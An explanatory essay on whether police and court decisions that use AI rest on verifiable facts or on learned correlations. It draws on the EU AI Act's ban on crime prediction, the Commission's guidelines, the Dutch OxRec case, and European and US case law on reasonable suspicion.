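# Requiring AI decisions to rest on verifiable facts rather than learned correlations

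## What the requirement asks of a decision

Some laws allow officials to act against a person only based on facts that someone else can check. A European Union rule on crime prediction contains the phrase "objective and verifiable facts", and police in the United States need specific facts before they stop someone on the street. Most AI systems that assess people instead compare a person with records of past cases and produce an estimate. A verifiable fact is a statement about the case at hand that someone other than the decision-maker can check independently of the model's prediction. A learned correlation is a statistical link between inputs and outcomes that a model derived from past cases, whether or not anyone can state or explain it.

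In a hypothetical case, a driver takes a back road one night from her city to a border town, stays forty minutes and drives home. Roadside cameras read her number plate along the way, and a computer model compares her route with those of cars in which police once found smuggled goods. The model flags her car because the routes are closely similar, and a patrol pulls her over. In another version, without the model, an officer parked outside a petrol station sees a man pass her a package through the car window and sees her pay him in cash.

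The officer at the petrol station can cite something the driver did. The patrol can too, up to a point, since camera records can prove she drove that road. The flag adds a comparison with other people's journeys. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) found that the US Border Patrol runs a programme much like the invented one.

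### How a model comes to flag a car

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a description of a case, written as a row of numbers called input variables, and returns a prediction score, which people usually read as a probability. For a car, the input variables might be whether the border trip was short, whether it followed back roads and whether it took place at night, each written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The operator picks a threshold, and any car that scores above it gets a flag.

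A very small model of this kind could be:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 2 × short trip + 1.5 × back road + 1 × night

All three variables are 1 for the driver, so z is 0.5 and the score is about 0.62. The same trip at noon gives a z of −0.5 and a score of about 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the patrol stops her at night but not at noon.

The weights in that formula come from training rather than being chosen by hand. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, here cars labeled by whether police found contraband in them. A program scores every car, measures how far the scores are from the outcomes, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Only the error guides these adjustments, so any pattern that reduces it is liable to be kept, regardless of why the pattern exists.

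Developers usually have a particular function in mind, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of training examples perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the program finds. Their standard illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because people photograph cows on grass and camels in the desert. In a more troubling medical case, a model meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to spot a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and the token's position differed between hospitals. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the model could identify hospital systems almost perfectly but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals not in its training data.

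Something similar could happen to the driver. If officers search every car at one checkpoint and few cars elsewhere, most of the finds in the file will come from that checkpoint. A model trained on the file will raise the score of anyone who passes through the checkpoint, even if smugglers are no more likely than other people to use that road.

A model can learn such a pattern even when it is rare in the data. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) tied certain actors' names to positive or negative film reviews, then tested the trained classifier on reviews where the name suggested the wrong answer. Names that appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews already had a significant effect. When a fifth of the reviews with a given name belonged to the opposite class, accuracy on the misleading reviews still dropped by 4%. A model also may not rely on the best available predictor. *On the Foundations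 of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied separately how well a feature predicted the answer and how easily a network could extract it, and found that deep networks lean towards the easily extracted features and away from the statistically optimal choice.

A model can rely on learned correlations and still be readable. The three-variable formula relies on them, yet anyone can look at it and see that driving at night pushed the driver over the threshold. A large neural network may have billions of parameters, too many for anyone to read in this way. *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and the algorithms themselves and the scale at which they run. A court order might overcome the secrecy, and an expert witness the lack of training, but neither does much about the algorithms. An opaque model is therefore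 one whose route from input to output people cannot follow by reading it, even when they have all its parameters.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this to training, in which people specify how a model learns but leave open what it learns. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have reverse-engineered some internal mechanisms, but the strongest evidence comes from narrow tasks such as working out who receives something in a sentence. A score for a driver's route might draw on many mechanisms of that size at once.

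### Four conditions

A demand that a decision rest on verifiable facts contains at least four separate conditions:

- The fact condition: the statements a decision relies on are true, and people can check them.
- The support condition: those statements justify the conclusion to the degree the decision requires.
- The basis condition: the decision came about because of those statements, and does not merely agree with them.
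- The checking condition: someone independent of the developer and the user can confirm that the other three conditions hold.

These are easy to confuse because in ordinary cases they tend to succeed or fail together. With small changes to the driver's story, some succeed while others fail.

Suppose a camera reads the last digit of her plate as a 2 when it is a 7, and the plate ending in 2 belongs to a stolen car. A match with a stolen car is a good reason to stop someone, and the patrol stops her for exactly that reason. Only the fact is wrong. An outsider with the photograph, the list of stolen cars and the radio log could establish all of this, including the mistake. (Strictly, nobody can confirm a condition that fails. What survives here is the outsider's access to the evidence.)

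Police have made stops like this. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes a lawsuit over a 12-year-old whom police in Española, New Mexico, handcuffed after a camera confused the same two digits. CBS verified more than a dozen wrongful stops, including this one. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) counts at least 27 mistaken stops, detentions and arrests since 2018. The institute is a law firm whose clients are suing two cities over such cameras, so it has an interest in the count, but it attributes only about a third of the cases to machine error. In the rest, people entered wrong information or misread what the system showed.

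A system can also read a plate correctly but match it to an incorrect record. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covered two months of alerts from cameras inside police cars. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the list and later learned that the car was not stolen, while 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen vehicle. Many of the plates had stayed on the list after the owner got the car back, according to 404 Media's *LAPD regularly pulled over innocent people*. Checking the photograph against the plate would have caught none of these errors, because the fact that needed checking was whether the car was stolen.

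Even when every statement behind a decision is true, the statements may give the decision little support. Suppose the police publish a rule, "stop any car that makes a short night trip to the border by the back road", and the patrol applies it to the driver, who did make that trip. If 10,000 cars a year fit the description and 50 of them carry contraband, the rate is one in 200. That is perhaps ten times the rate among cars in general, so the trip is some evidence of smuggling, but 199 of every 200 drivers the rule catches have done nothing wrong. Whether one in 200 is enough depends on what the police want to do, since it might justify a second look at the camera footage but hardly an arrest. Some true statements give no support at all. If nine in ten smugglers use the main motorway, and nine in ten other drivers do too, then a driver's use of it is no evidence that she is smuggling.

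It is harder to tell from the outside whether a decision meets the basis condition, because everything in the file may be in order. A detective sees the driver accept an open bag of illegal pills and writes an accurate note, which would be enough to justify a stop. The patrol officers who pull her over have not read the note. They stop her because the model flagged her route, and only later find the note and copy it into their report. Tau and Burke describe a similar real practice, known as wall stops, in which local police cite a traffic offence to conceal that a tip from federal agents prompted the stop.

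The driver may have little to complain about, since good grounds for the stop existed all along. The next driver, whose route gets the same flag but about whom no detective has written anything, has more reason to complain, because the patrol would have stopped her too. The note played no part in the decision, so it did not limit whom the police could stop, and setting such a limit is a large part of the reason for requiring facts.

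In the remaining case, the decision is sound but no outsider can confirm it. The detective's note is an input to the system and raises the driver's score, which leads to the stop. The driver's records are accurate and the grounds are strong. But the vendor treats the model as a trade secret, or the agency has deleted its logs, or the examiner has everything and still cannot work out whether the note or the route produced the flag, so neither the driver nor a judge can tell that the police treated her properly.

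The word "verifiable" tends to obscure this last problem. A judge can verify that the pills changed hands by hearing the detective. That testimony settles the fact condition but not the basis condition, since the detective knows nothing about how the model arrived at its score. A court can at least ask a human decision-maker how they reached a decision and weigh the answer, but it needs some other kind of evidence for an opaque model.

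### Facts need generalisations too

Officials cannot decide by facts alone, because a fact about the driver leads to a conclusion about smuggling only through a generalisation, for example that people who pay cash for small packages through car windows at night are often buying something illegal. Without that generalisation, the officer at the petrol station has seen a woman buy something but has no reason to suspect that it is illegal.

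American judges have disagreed about almost exactly this scene. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Nathan Dunlap*, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided in 2007, a plainclothes officer saw Dunlap give a man money on a Philadelphia street corner and receive small objects in return. The officer had made fifteen to twenty drug arrests in the area and took the exchange for a drug deal. Another officer arrested Dunlap and found three packets of crack cocaine. The court held that the police had lacked probable cause, the threshold for an arrest, and reversed the conviction. It reasoned that experience is a "lens" through which to view the facts, not an additional fact. Otherwise, an officer's experience would add to the suspicion against everyone the officer watched.

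Chief Justice Roberts (2008), dissenting when the US Supreme Court declined to take the case, reached the opposite conclusion from the same observations. In his view, a hand-to-hand exchange of cash for small objects on the street is the "classic" drug transaction. In 2009, after *Dunlap*, the Pennsylvania court upheld an arrest that followed a similar exchange. CaseMine's *Clarifying the Role of Police Experience in Probable Cause* explains that it did so because the officer's experience and the setting together supplied a sufficient link to what he had seen.

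The judges in *Dunlap* disagreed about a generalisation, not about what happened on the corner. The officer had learned that generalisation from a small number of past cases, somewhat as a model learns from training data. A model's generalisation may well be better, since it can draw on thousands of cases, and anyone with suitable test data can measure its error rate, which is rarely possible with a police officer's hunch. But a lawyer can ask the officer what he thought the exchange meant, and how many similar exchanges had turned out to be innocent. The *Dunlap* court's point about experience also seems to apply to a model, because its good record is not a fact about the driver.

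So the useful question is which generalisations are acceptable and who can examine them. Machine-learning research offers no single test for this. Bell and Wang coded 65 papers in the first round of their analysis and found very few that used a formal causal definition of spurious correlation. Researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held up on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it did social harm.

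These standards can give different answers about the same pattern. Driving on a back road at night looks relevant to smuggling, and an experienced officer might well rely on it. But the pattern may stop working once smugglers learn of it and change roads, and it may lead officers to repeatedly stop people who live along that road and work late. An engineer with fresh data can check whether the pattern still predicts smuggling. The residents can better explain why so many innocent people drive there at night, but they can raise the point only if someone can tell them that the road counted against them.

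## What counts as an objective and verifiable fact

The phrase "objective and verifiable facts" comes from Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The article bans some AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime, but exempts systems that support a human judgement already based on such facts. The Act does not define the phrase, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the official guidance does not directly define it either.

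A definition therefore has to come from the surrounding wording and from the examples in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can settle what the article means.

### What the article bans

The ban applies only to systems that assess the risk that a natural person (a human being, not a company) will commit a criminal offence, and that do so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. It covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it, so it applies to developers as well as police forces.

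Suppose a European police force used the model that flagged the driver on her way back from the border town. The European Commission counts possible ongoing offences as well as future ones, so a score for the chance that she is smuggling would be a risk assessment of a person. If the model scored roads instead of drivers, and the police then watched the road with the highest score, the ban would not apply. Recital 42, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, excludes from the ban customs tools that predict where drugs are likely to be, for example from known trafficking routes. But once a system uses a place's score as an input for judging a person, the Commission treats it as a system that assesses people.

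The offence also has to be criminal. The ban does not cover a tool that looks for petty traffic offences or tax irregularities in an administrative investigation, even if investigators come across signs of a crime. It also does not cover a company that profiles customers to protect its own money, unless the company acts for the police or is legally required to look for particular crimes, as banks are under anti-money-laundering law.

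Profiling has the same meaning as in EU data protection law, which lists behaviour, reliability and movements among the aspects of a person that a system might evaluate. The European Commission adds that a system profiles someone whenever it applies a description of a type of offender, built from other people's crimes, to that person. This covers many learned correlations about people, including those the route model applies to the driver.

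Recital 42 lists nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of personality traits and characteristics. Most of these are easy to check. A clerk can look up where someone was born, for example. So a statement can be verifiable and still not be enough, on its own, to justify a prediction. The items on the list lack a connection with a crime, and the article's words "directly linked to a criminal activity" exclude far more than "verifiable" does.

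The word "solely" could make the ban trivial to avoid. A developer might add the day's weather to the inputs and argue that the score no longer depends on profiling alone. The European Commission tries to close this gap by requiring any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". Its main example is a set of previously established facts.

The exclusion covers AI that supports a human assessment of whether a person is involved in a criminal activity, provided that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The word "already" means that an officer must have such facts before she can rely on the exclusion to take a case further with a model. If she has nothing until the model produces a score, she may not rely on it, however carefully she reads the score. Recital 42 ties the facts to "a reasonable suspicion", a phrase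 American law also uses for the threshold for a police stop.

Under this wording, the human assessment must rest on the facts, but the model may rely on something else. The article imposes the fact condition and part of the support condition on the officer, but does not clearly impose the basis condition on the model. The European Commission makes this less clear in one passage, where it expects the human assessor to ensure that "any AI prediction" rests on such facts. That would demand much more of the officer, who would have to know what the prediction relied on.

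### A working definition

The guidelines' chapter on social scoring, which is banned separately, also helps identify verifiable facts. In it, the European Commission divides characteristics into known, inferred and predicted. A known characteristic comes from information that someone gave the system as an input, and is usually verifiable. An inferred one comes from other information, usually through an AI system. A predicted one is an estimate from patterns, with less than 100% accuracy. For example, the driver's registered address is known, her night shifts are inferred from cameras often recording her car after midnight, and her 62% chance of carrying contraband is predicted.

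The Commission does not formally extend these labels to crime prediction, but it objects to a crime prediction tool that uses inferred, predictive information, which it calls "non-objective and hard to verify".

The labels have a weakness, because whether a statement counts as "known" depends on how it reached the system, and one system's prediction can be another's input. If a bank's fraud score is added to a police database as one more column, it counts as known for the police model. It is safer to check where a statement came from and whether anything other than a model's estimate can confirm it.

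As a working definition for Article 5(1)(d), an objective and verifiable fact is a statement about something a person did or took part in. The statement connects the person with a criminal activity, someone can check it without relying on a system's estimate, and the human assessor had it before using the system.

If an officer saw the driver pay cash at the petrol station, that purchase would arguably count as an objective and verifiable fact, but her trip would not, because only the model's comparison links it to smuggling.

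### The Commission's examples

In one of the European Commission's examples, national tax authorities run every taxpayer's return through a tool that predicts criminal tax offences. The tool profiles people using double nationality, place of birth, number of children and opaque inferred variables. The Commission considers it normally prohibited. The working definition gives the same result for two separate reasons. The checkable inputs have no link with tax fraud, and nobody can readily check the inferred variables.

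Another tool scores children and adolescents for the risk of "future violent and property offending". It uses their relationships with other people and those people's risk levels, so a child's score can rise because a brother's score is high. Police then register and monitor the children and refer them to youth care services. The family relationship is easy to verify, but the brother's score is a prediction, and neither is something the child did. The Commission thinks the ban is likely to apply to this tool too.

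In one example of a permitted use, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because of facts such as their participation in dark web chats about buying weapons. An AI system then combines crime-location data with number-plate records for the suspects' cars. The chats clearly fit the definition because investigators can produce them, they concern a specific crime, and they took place before the AI system was used.

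The crowd classifier is a harder case. It labels people's behaviour in a crowd, for instance as dangerous behaviour suggesting that someone is about to commit a crime, and a human reviews the label before anyone acts. The European Commission allows it because the assessment then rests on facts about what the person did. But nobody had any facts about the person until the classifier singled them out, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the assessment "already" rest on facts.

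Whether a claim counts as a verifiable fact also depends on how the behaviour is described. Anyone can check footage to see whether a man walked up and down a platform four times with one hand inside his jacket. The description of his behaviour as dangerous is a label the system learned from earlier footage. The Commission's example avoids this difficulty by assuming from the start that the behaviour is "reasonably suspicious". The example works only if the reviewer watches the footage and reaches her own view of what the man did. Whether reviewers do this or defer to the label is an empirical question.

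The most awkward example is a tool that gives judges a risk score when they decide whether to hold someone accused of a serious crime in pre-trial detention. Its training data include the criminal histories of people in similar cases, as well as age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. The European Commission lists this tool among those the ban does not cover. Yet it considers a police tool that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status to be prohibited, although income is no more closely connected to a particular crime than marital status is.

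The difference between the two cases lies outside the model. The person in the courtroom already faces an accusation, whereas the terrorism tool can score anyone. The guidelines do not identify the facts in the courtroom example, but the European Commission is more explicit in a separate set of examples of high-risk systems. It says a tool that scores young suspects for reoffending is based on "verifiable facts" because police use it after detaining them. When prisons use such a tool, the Commission accepts either a conviction or detention on suspicion.

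The existence of a past decision is a weak kind of fact. Anyone can verify that the police detained a teenager, but that does not prove that they had good grounds for doing so.

The same set of examples includes a tool for finding suspects when a child goes missing. It analyses registered sex offenders in the neighbourhood, their movements and the types of children they previously abused. The European Commission treats it as outside the ban when past crimes and "other verifiable facts" support the assessment. A past conviction meets the article's literal requirement of a link to *a* criminal activity, even though it does not link the person to this child's disappearance.

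The examples are broadly consistent if verifiable facts are only a precondition for using a model. On that reading, once something checkable connects a person with a crime, the model may use almost anything to assess them, subject to other laws. The examples are inconsistent if facts are supposed to limit what the model relies on. The article's wording favours the first reading, since it exempts AI that supports an assessment already based on facts. But recital 42 also says that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", which is hard to reconcile with the courtroom tool, because it could give two defendants facing the same charge on the same evidence different scores if only one of them has a job.

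### A tool that passed the entry condition

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted offenders, and uses an algorithm called OxRec to estimate whether those people will reoffend. Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026) date its introduction to 2018 in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is used about 44,000 times a year. Everyone it scores is already a suspect or an offender, so on the European Commission's approach the entry condition would not be an obstacle. In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission cites a Dutch validation study of OxRec to illustrate the opportunities that crime prediction offers.

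*Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), published a year after those guidelines by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, which oversees the Dutch justice system, reports that formulas in the probation service's algorithm had been swapped, so it had never predicted reoffending accurately. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations misjudged the risk, and it told the probation service to fix the algorithm quickly or suspend it. A judge could have confirmed that every conviction in the files was correct and still missed the mistake, because it was in the formulas.

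The inspectorate also objected to variables that could lead to discrimination. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government identified these as a neighbourhood score and income level. It added that OxRec makes no direct distinction by race or ethnicity, and that strict conditions can justify distinctions by neighbourhood and income. The AI Act may also not cover a tool like this at all. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec to explore where classical statistics ends and artificial intelligence begins. A tool that counts as classical statistics would need no exclusion, because the ban would not apply to it.

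Police and probation tools that the exclusion exempts from the ban are supposed to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems instead, including oversight by trained people with the authority to stop the system. Those rules do not apply to this category until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the necessary technical standards were late. Data protection law and criminal procedure apply in the meantime.

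The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the penalties since August 2025. The same amendment added two more prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, highlights a ban on "nudifier" apps.

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series.

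### When a machine supplies the fact

So far the facts have come from people or from records that people can read. Suppose instead that street sensors signal a gunshot at a corner at 23:14, and an officer stops a man walking away from it. The European Commission places gunshot detectors outside the ban because they locate events and do not assess individuals. In its high-risk examples, the Commission similarly treats software that matches bullet markings with a database as a way of searching files. These classifications do not settle whether the officer may cite the alert as a fact against the man.

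A gunshot alert can involve three separate claims. The first is that the system issued an alert at 23:14, which its log can prove, but this is a fact about the system. The second is that someone fired a gun at the corner, which shell casings, witnesses or the recording might confirm. The third is that the man walking past fired it. The alert alone does little to support this, since the system would have issued the same alert whoever was walking past.

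Similarly, a face-match score of 0.93 is a fact about how similar two images are. Whether the man in the video is the wanted person is a further claim, and investigators have only a lead until they test it with fingerprints, identity documents or evidence of where he was that evening. When police stopped the drivers over misread number plates, they treated a lead as a fact.

Still, a match or an alert is easier to turn into a verifiable fact than a risk score is. Whether someone fired a gun is already settled before the officer acts. A prediction that a child will commit a burglary within five years cannot be checked on the day police open a file. The driver's 62% score cannot be verified before the search it was meant to justify. The search would show whether she has contraband, but one result could not establish that 62% was the right figure.

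The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's overview of the bans, gives the example of police predicting riots or terrorism solely from people's facial features. A face-matching program could start from the same photograph and at least produce a claim that someone can test before making an arrest. (Live face recognition in public places has its own prohibition and exceptions in the Act.)

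### What the Court required in *Ligue des droits humains*

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the automated screening of airline passengers, in a case brought by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group. Under an EU directive, a unit in each member state checks booking records against databases and "pre-determined criteria" before the passengers land, even if nobody suspects them beforehand. The Court noted a substantial error rate, with human reviewers rejecting the automated match for at least five out of every six people identified in 2018 and 2019.

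The Court let the screening continue but interpreted the directive strictly. The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. They may draw on how people actually behave when they prepare for and take a flight, but may not disadvantage people because of race, religion, political opinions or similar characteristics, even through neutral wording. The units must also review the criteria regularly to reduce false matches.

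The Court read the word "pre-determined" as ruling out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention or review. It also objected to the opacity of such systems, because if nobody can work out why a program produced a match, the human review may become pointless and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court.

These two reasons cover slightly different systems. A model frozen after training does not change its own weights, so a screening unit might argue that it is pre-determined. The objection about opacity still applies just as strongly if people cannot follow how the model reached a match.

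A person must then review each match individually, using clear and objective review criteria, and the unit must document the process. The unit may pass a result to the police only if the review finds something capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion. Where the human and automated results differ, the authorities must give preference to the human one. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, although the authorities need not disclose them during the administrative procedure. If a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works, and so must the passenger, except where state security is under threat.

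The judgment concerns passenger data and predates the AI Act. The European Commission nevertheless suggests that the judgment may help interpret "human assessment" in Article 5(1)(d) of the Act. Oddly, the Commission describes the passenger screening as "an advanced AI system", although the Court had excluded self-learning AI from an important part of the screening.

The order also differs, because with passenger data the automated screening comes first and a person then looks for grounds, while Article 5(1)(d) requires the grounds to exist already. The Court set an order closer to the article's for later requests for stored passenger data. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that an independent body must first find "objective evidence capable of giving rise to a reasonable suspicion".

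The crowd classifier follows the same order as passenger screening. If the Court's standard for reviewing matches applied to it, the reviewer would have to find something in the footage that could justify suspecting the man on the platform. Confirming that the system had labelled him as dangerous would not be enough. A court would also have to be able to examine the footage and how the classifier works.

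## Reasonable suspicion as facts plus inference

In the United States, reasonable suspicion is the minimum police need to stop someone on the street or pull over a car on suspicion of a crime. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) the Supreme Court established what that means for a brief stop.

One afternoon in October 1963, Martin McFadden, a plain-clothes detective in Cleveland, noticed two men on a street corner. He could not say why he had noticed them, except that "they didn't look right to me". He watched them from a shop entrance for ten to twelve minutes. The men took turns walking past the same shop window, looking in and returning to the corner to confer. They made about a dozen trips, and a third man briefly joined them. McFadden suspected that they were planning an armed robbery. He followed them, asked for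 their names, patted down all three and found revolvers on two.

The trial court thought McFadden had lacked probable cause for an arrest, but the Supreme Court upheld Terry's conviction for carrying a concealed weapon. It held that an officer "must be able to point to specific and articulable facts" which, together with rational inferences from them, justify the intrusion. The Court required this so that a neutral judge could scrutinise what the officer did. If McFadden had searched the men at first glance, he could have told a judge only about his feeling about them.

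*Terry* therefore includes both the fact condition and the support condition. None of the dozen trips was illegal, so much depended on what McFadden inferred from them. He had been a policeman for 39 years and had patrolled that part of the city for shoplifters and pickpockets for 30 of them. The Court did not ask how many of the people he had seen behave this way turned out to be robbers.

### Where an algorithm enters

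Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, divides the legal analysis into two steps, establishing the facts and then deciding whether they support an inference of crime. He uses the term "automated suspicion algorithm" for a machine learning system that searches government data for people likely to be committing crimes. He argues that such a system intrudes on the second step, which only humans had performed before.

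In the hypothetical case of the driver returning from the border, the camera records provide the facts. The model then provides the inference that links her trip to smuggling, as McFadden's experience provided the inference in Cleveland. A gunshot sensor, unlike the model, provides facts.

Rich concludes that the algorithm's output cannot create reasonable suspicion by itself. Police and judges have to weigh it as part of the "totality of the circumstances", meaning everything the officer knew at the time. The route model, for example, has three pieces of information about the driver's trip. If the officer who catches up with her sees a nurse's uniform and a hospital parking permit, those facts weaken the suspicion, but the score cannot reflect them.

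Adding a score to other facts risks double counting. The driver's score of 0.62 already reflects the short trip, the back road and the hour. An officer who cites the score and all three facts has listed four grounds but has only three. The Pennsylvania court in *Dunlap* had a similar worry when it refused to treat an officer's experience as an extra fact. A judge can correct for double counting only by finding out what went into the score.

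### Generalisations that courts already accept

American courts have often let police rely on what is usually true of people in a certain situation. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case, drug agents at Honolulu airport stopped a traveller who had 1,063 grams of cocaine in his carry-on luggage. The agents knew that he had paid $2,100 for two round-trip tickets from a roll of $20 bills, that his telephone was listed under a different name, and that he had flown to Miami, a source city for drugs. He had stayed there for only 48 hours, looked nervous and checked no luggage.

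Much of this matched a "drug courier profile", a list of traits that agents had noticed in earlier smugglers. The appeals court had ruled the stop unlawful. When agents relied on traits that couriers tend to share, it required both evidence of ongoing crime and data showing that the combination did not also describe many innocent travellers. The Supreme Court rejected this test, so the government did not have to measure how often the profile was wrong.

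In *United States v. Sokolow*, the Court required the agent to state the factors behind the suspicion. It reasoned that these factors do not lose their value as evidence just because they also appear in a profile. By the same logic, matching the profile should not add to their value. An officer who relied on a model would then have to give the judge the underlying factors, not just the fact that the model flagged someone. This is easy with the three-variable route formula, but an opaque model may leave the officer with nothing to report except the flag.

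Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected that agents had applied the profile to almost anyone. In different cases they had found it suspicious to leave the plane first, last and in the middle. Barrett's *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms* cites a dissenting appeals judge, Wiener, who collected ten sets of similar contradictions from stops near the Mexican border, where officers had treated both dirty and clean cars as suspicious. A trained model has an advantage here because an officer cannot adjust its weights to fit a particular car.

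In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted a conclusion from a source that could not explain itself. A trained dog named Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the door of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, though he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. Florida's highest court wanted records of the dog's performance in the field, including his false alerts. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court may presume that the dog's alert provides probable cause, unless the defendant offers conflicting evidence.

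The Court distrusted field records because nobody notices when a dog misses hidden drugs, and an apparent false alert may be a response to drugs that were there earlier. A trainer can recognize both kinds of error because he or she knows where the drugs are.

This makes *Harris* the most useful precedent for someone defending an opaque model, since a judge can accept a dog's alert on the basis of test results without knowing how the dog produced it. But Aldo alerted to a smell at the car door, whereas the route model estimates what is in a car from where it has been. A controlled test of the model would also be difficult, because the developer would need a large set of ordinary journeys for which somebody knows whether each car carried contraband. The developer mostly has records of cars that police chose to search. *Harris* also entitles the defendant to question the dog's training and performance,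 and a defendant cannot question a model without knowing that it exists.

*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) relied on a much simpler generalisation, that the owner of a vehicle is often the person driving it. A sheriff's deputy looked up a truck's number plate and learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked. He assumed, correctly, that the owner was driving, and stopped the truck without trying to see who was at the wheel. The Supreme Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one, accepting the generalisation and reasoning that a revoked licence does not reliably keep people off the road. If the deputy had known that the owner was a man in his sixties and had seen a woman in her twenties driving, the inference would have failed.

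Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter, argued that the inference should have come from the deputy's training and experience, about which the state had offered no evidence. The majority replied that officers may rely on probabilities, and that the deputy had not relied on them alone, since he also knew who owned the truck and that the owner's licence had been revoked.

That reply helps distinguish Glover's stop from the hypothetical driver's. Glover's revoked licence was a checkable fact directly linked to an offence, and the generalisation was needed only to connect it with the person in the truck. For the hypothetical driver, a much weaker generalisation has to link the trip itself to an offence. Anyone can state the assumption in *Glover* in a sentence and think of exceptions to it, which would be much harder with a pattern spread over thousands of parameters.

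### An objective observer

The European Convention on Human Rights allows an arrest on reasonable suspicion of an offence. In *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. United Kingdom* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's courts, held that reasonable suspicion requires facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence.

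Police in Northern Ireland had arrested the three applicants under a law that required only an honest suspicion that someone was a terrorist. The British government pointed out that Fox and Campbell had earlier convictions for terrorist offences, and that police had questioned all three about specific acts. To protect its sources, it declined to reveal more.

The Court accepted that a government may keep such sources confidential, but the government still had to provide at least some facts or information from which the judges could tell that the suspicion was reasonable. By four votes to three, the judges found that it had not. The convictions were about seven years old and could reinforce a suspicion, but could not be its only basis.

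This is stricter than the European Commission's missing-child example, where past crimes help to place a tool outside the AI Act's ban. Under *Fox*, an old conviction would not be enough to arrest a registered sex offender, whatever the tool's score. The score might count as "information", a broader word than "facts", but a number alone would hardly satisfy an objective observer who did not know what it was based on or how often it was right.

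The European Court had reason to ask for more in *Fox* than *Terry* required, because *Fox* involved arrests followed by detention, whereas *Terry* involved a short encounter on the street. But in both cases the officer's sincerity was not enough, and someone else had to be able to assess the grounds.

### Accuracy and explanation

Legal scholars disagree about how much a more accurate prediction would improve on this. Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, is among the more optimistic, arguing that better predictions would mean fewer stops and searches of innocent people. He cites a finding that statistical predictions are on average 10% more accurate than individual human judgement. The figure comes from a 2000 review in a psychology journal, so it is weak evidence of how a modern model would compare with a police officer at a roadside.

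Simmons wants courts to put a number on reasonable suspicion. He thinks they left the standard vague largely because police and judges had no way to measure their own predictions. If the threshold were, say, a 20% chance of finding evidence of a crime, the hypothetical rule about night trips on the back road would fail, since only one car in 200 carried contraband. Under the present standard, the driver's lawyer has to persuade a judge that the rule is too weak without an agreed figure to compare it with. A numerical threshold would also make it important to check the scores. The driver's 0.62 would pass easily, but that result would be justified only if about 62 of every 100 cars with that score carry contraband.

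But he does not think accuracy is enough. He would exclude models that use race or religion, and he doubts that current algorithms can justify a stop on their own, because they often rely on broad generalisations rather than the suspect's own conduct. He also insists that judges must understand how an algorithm works.

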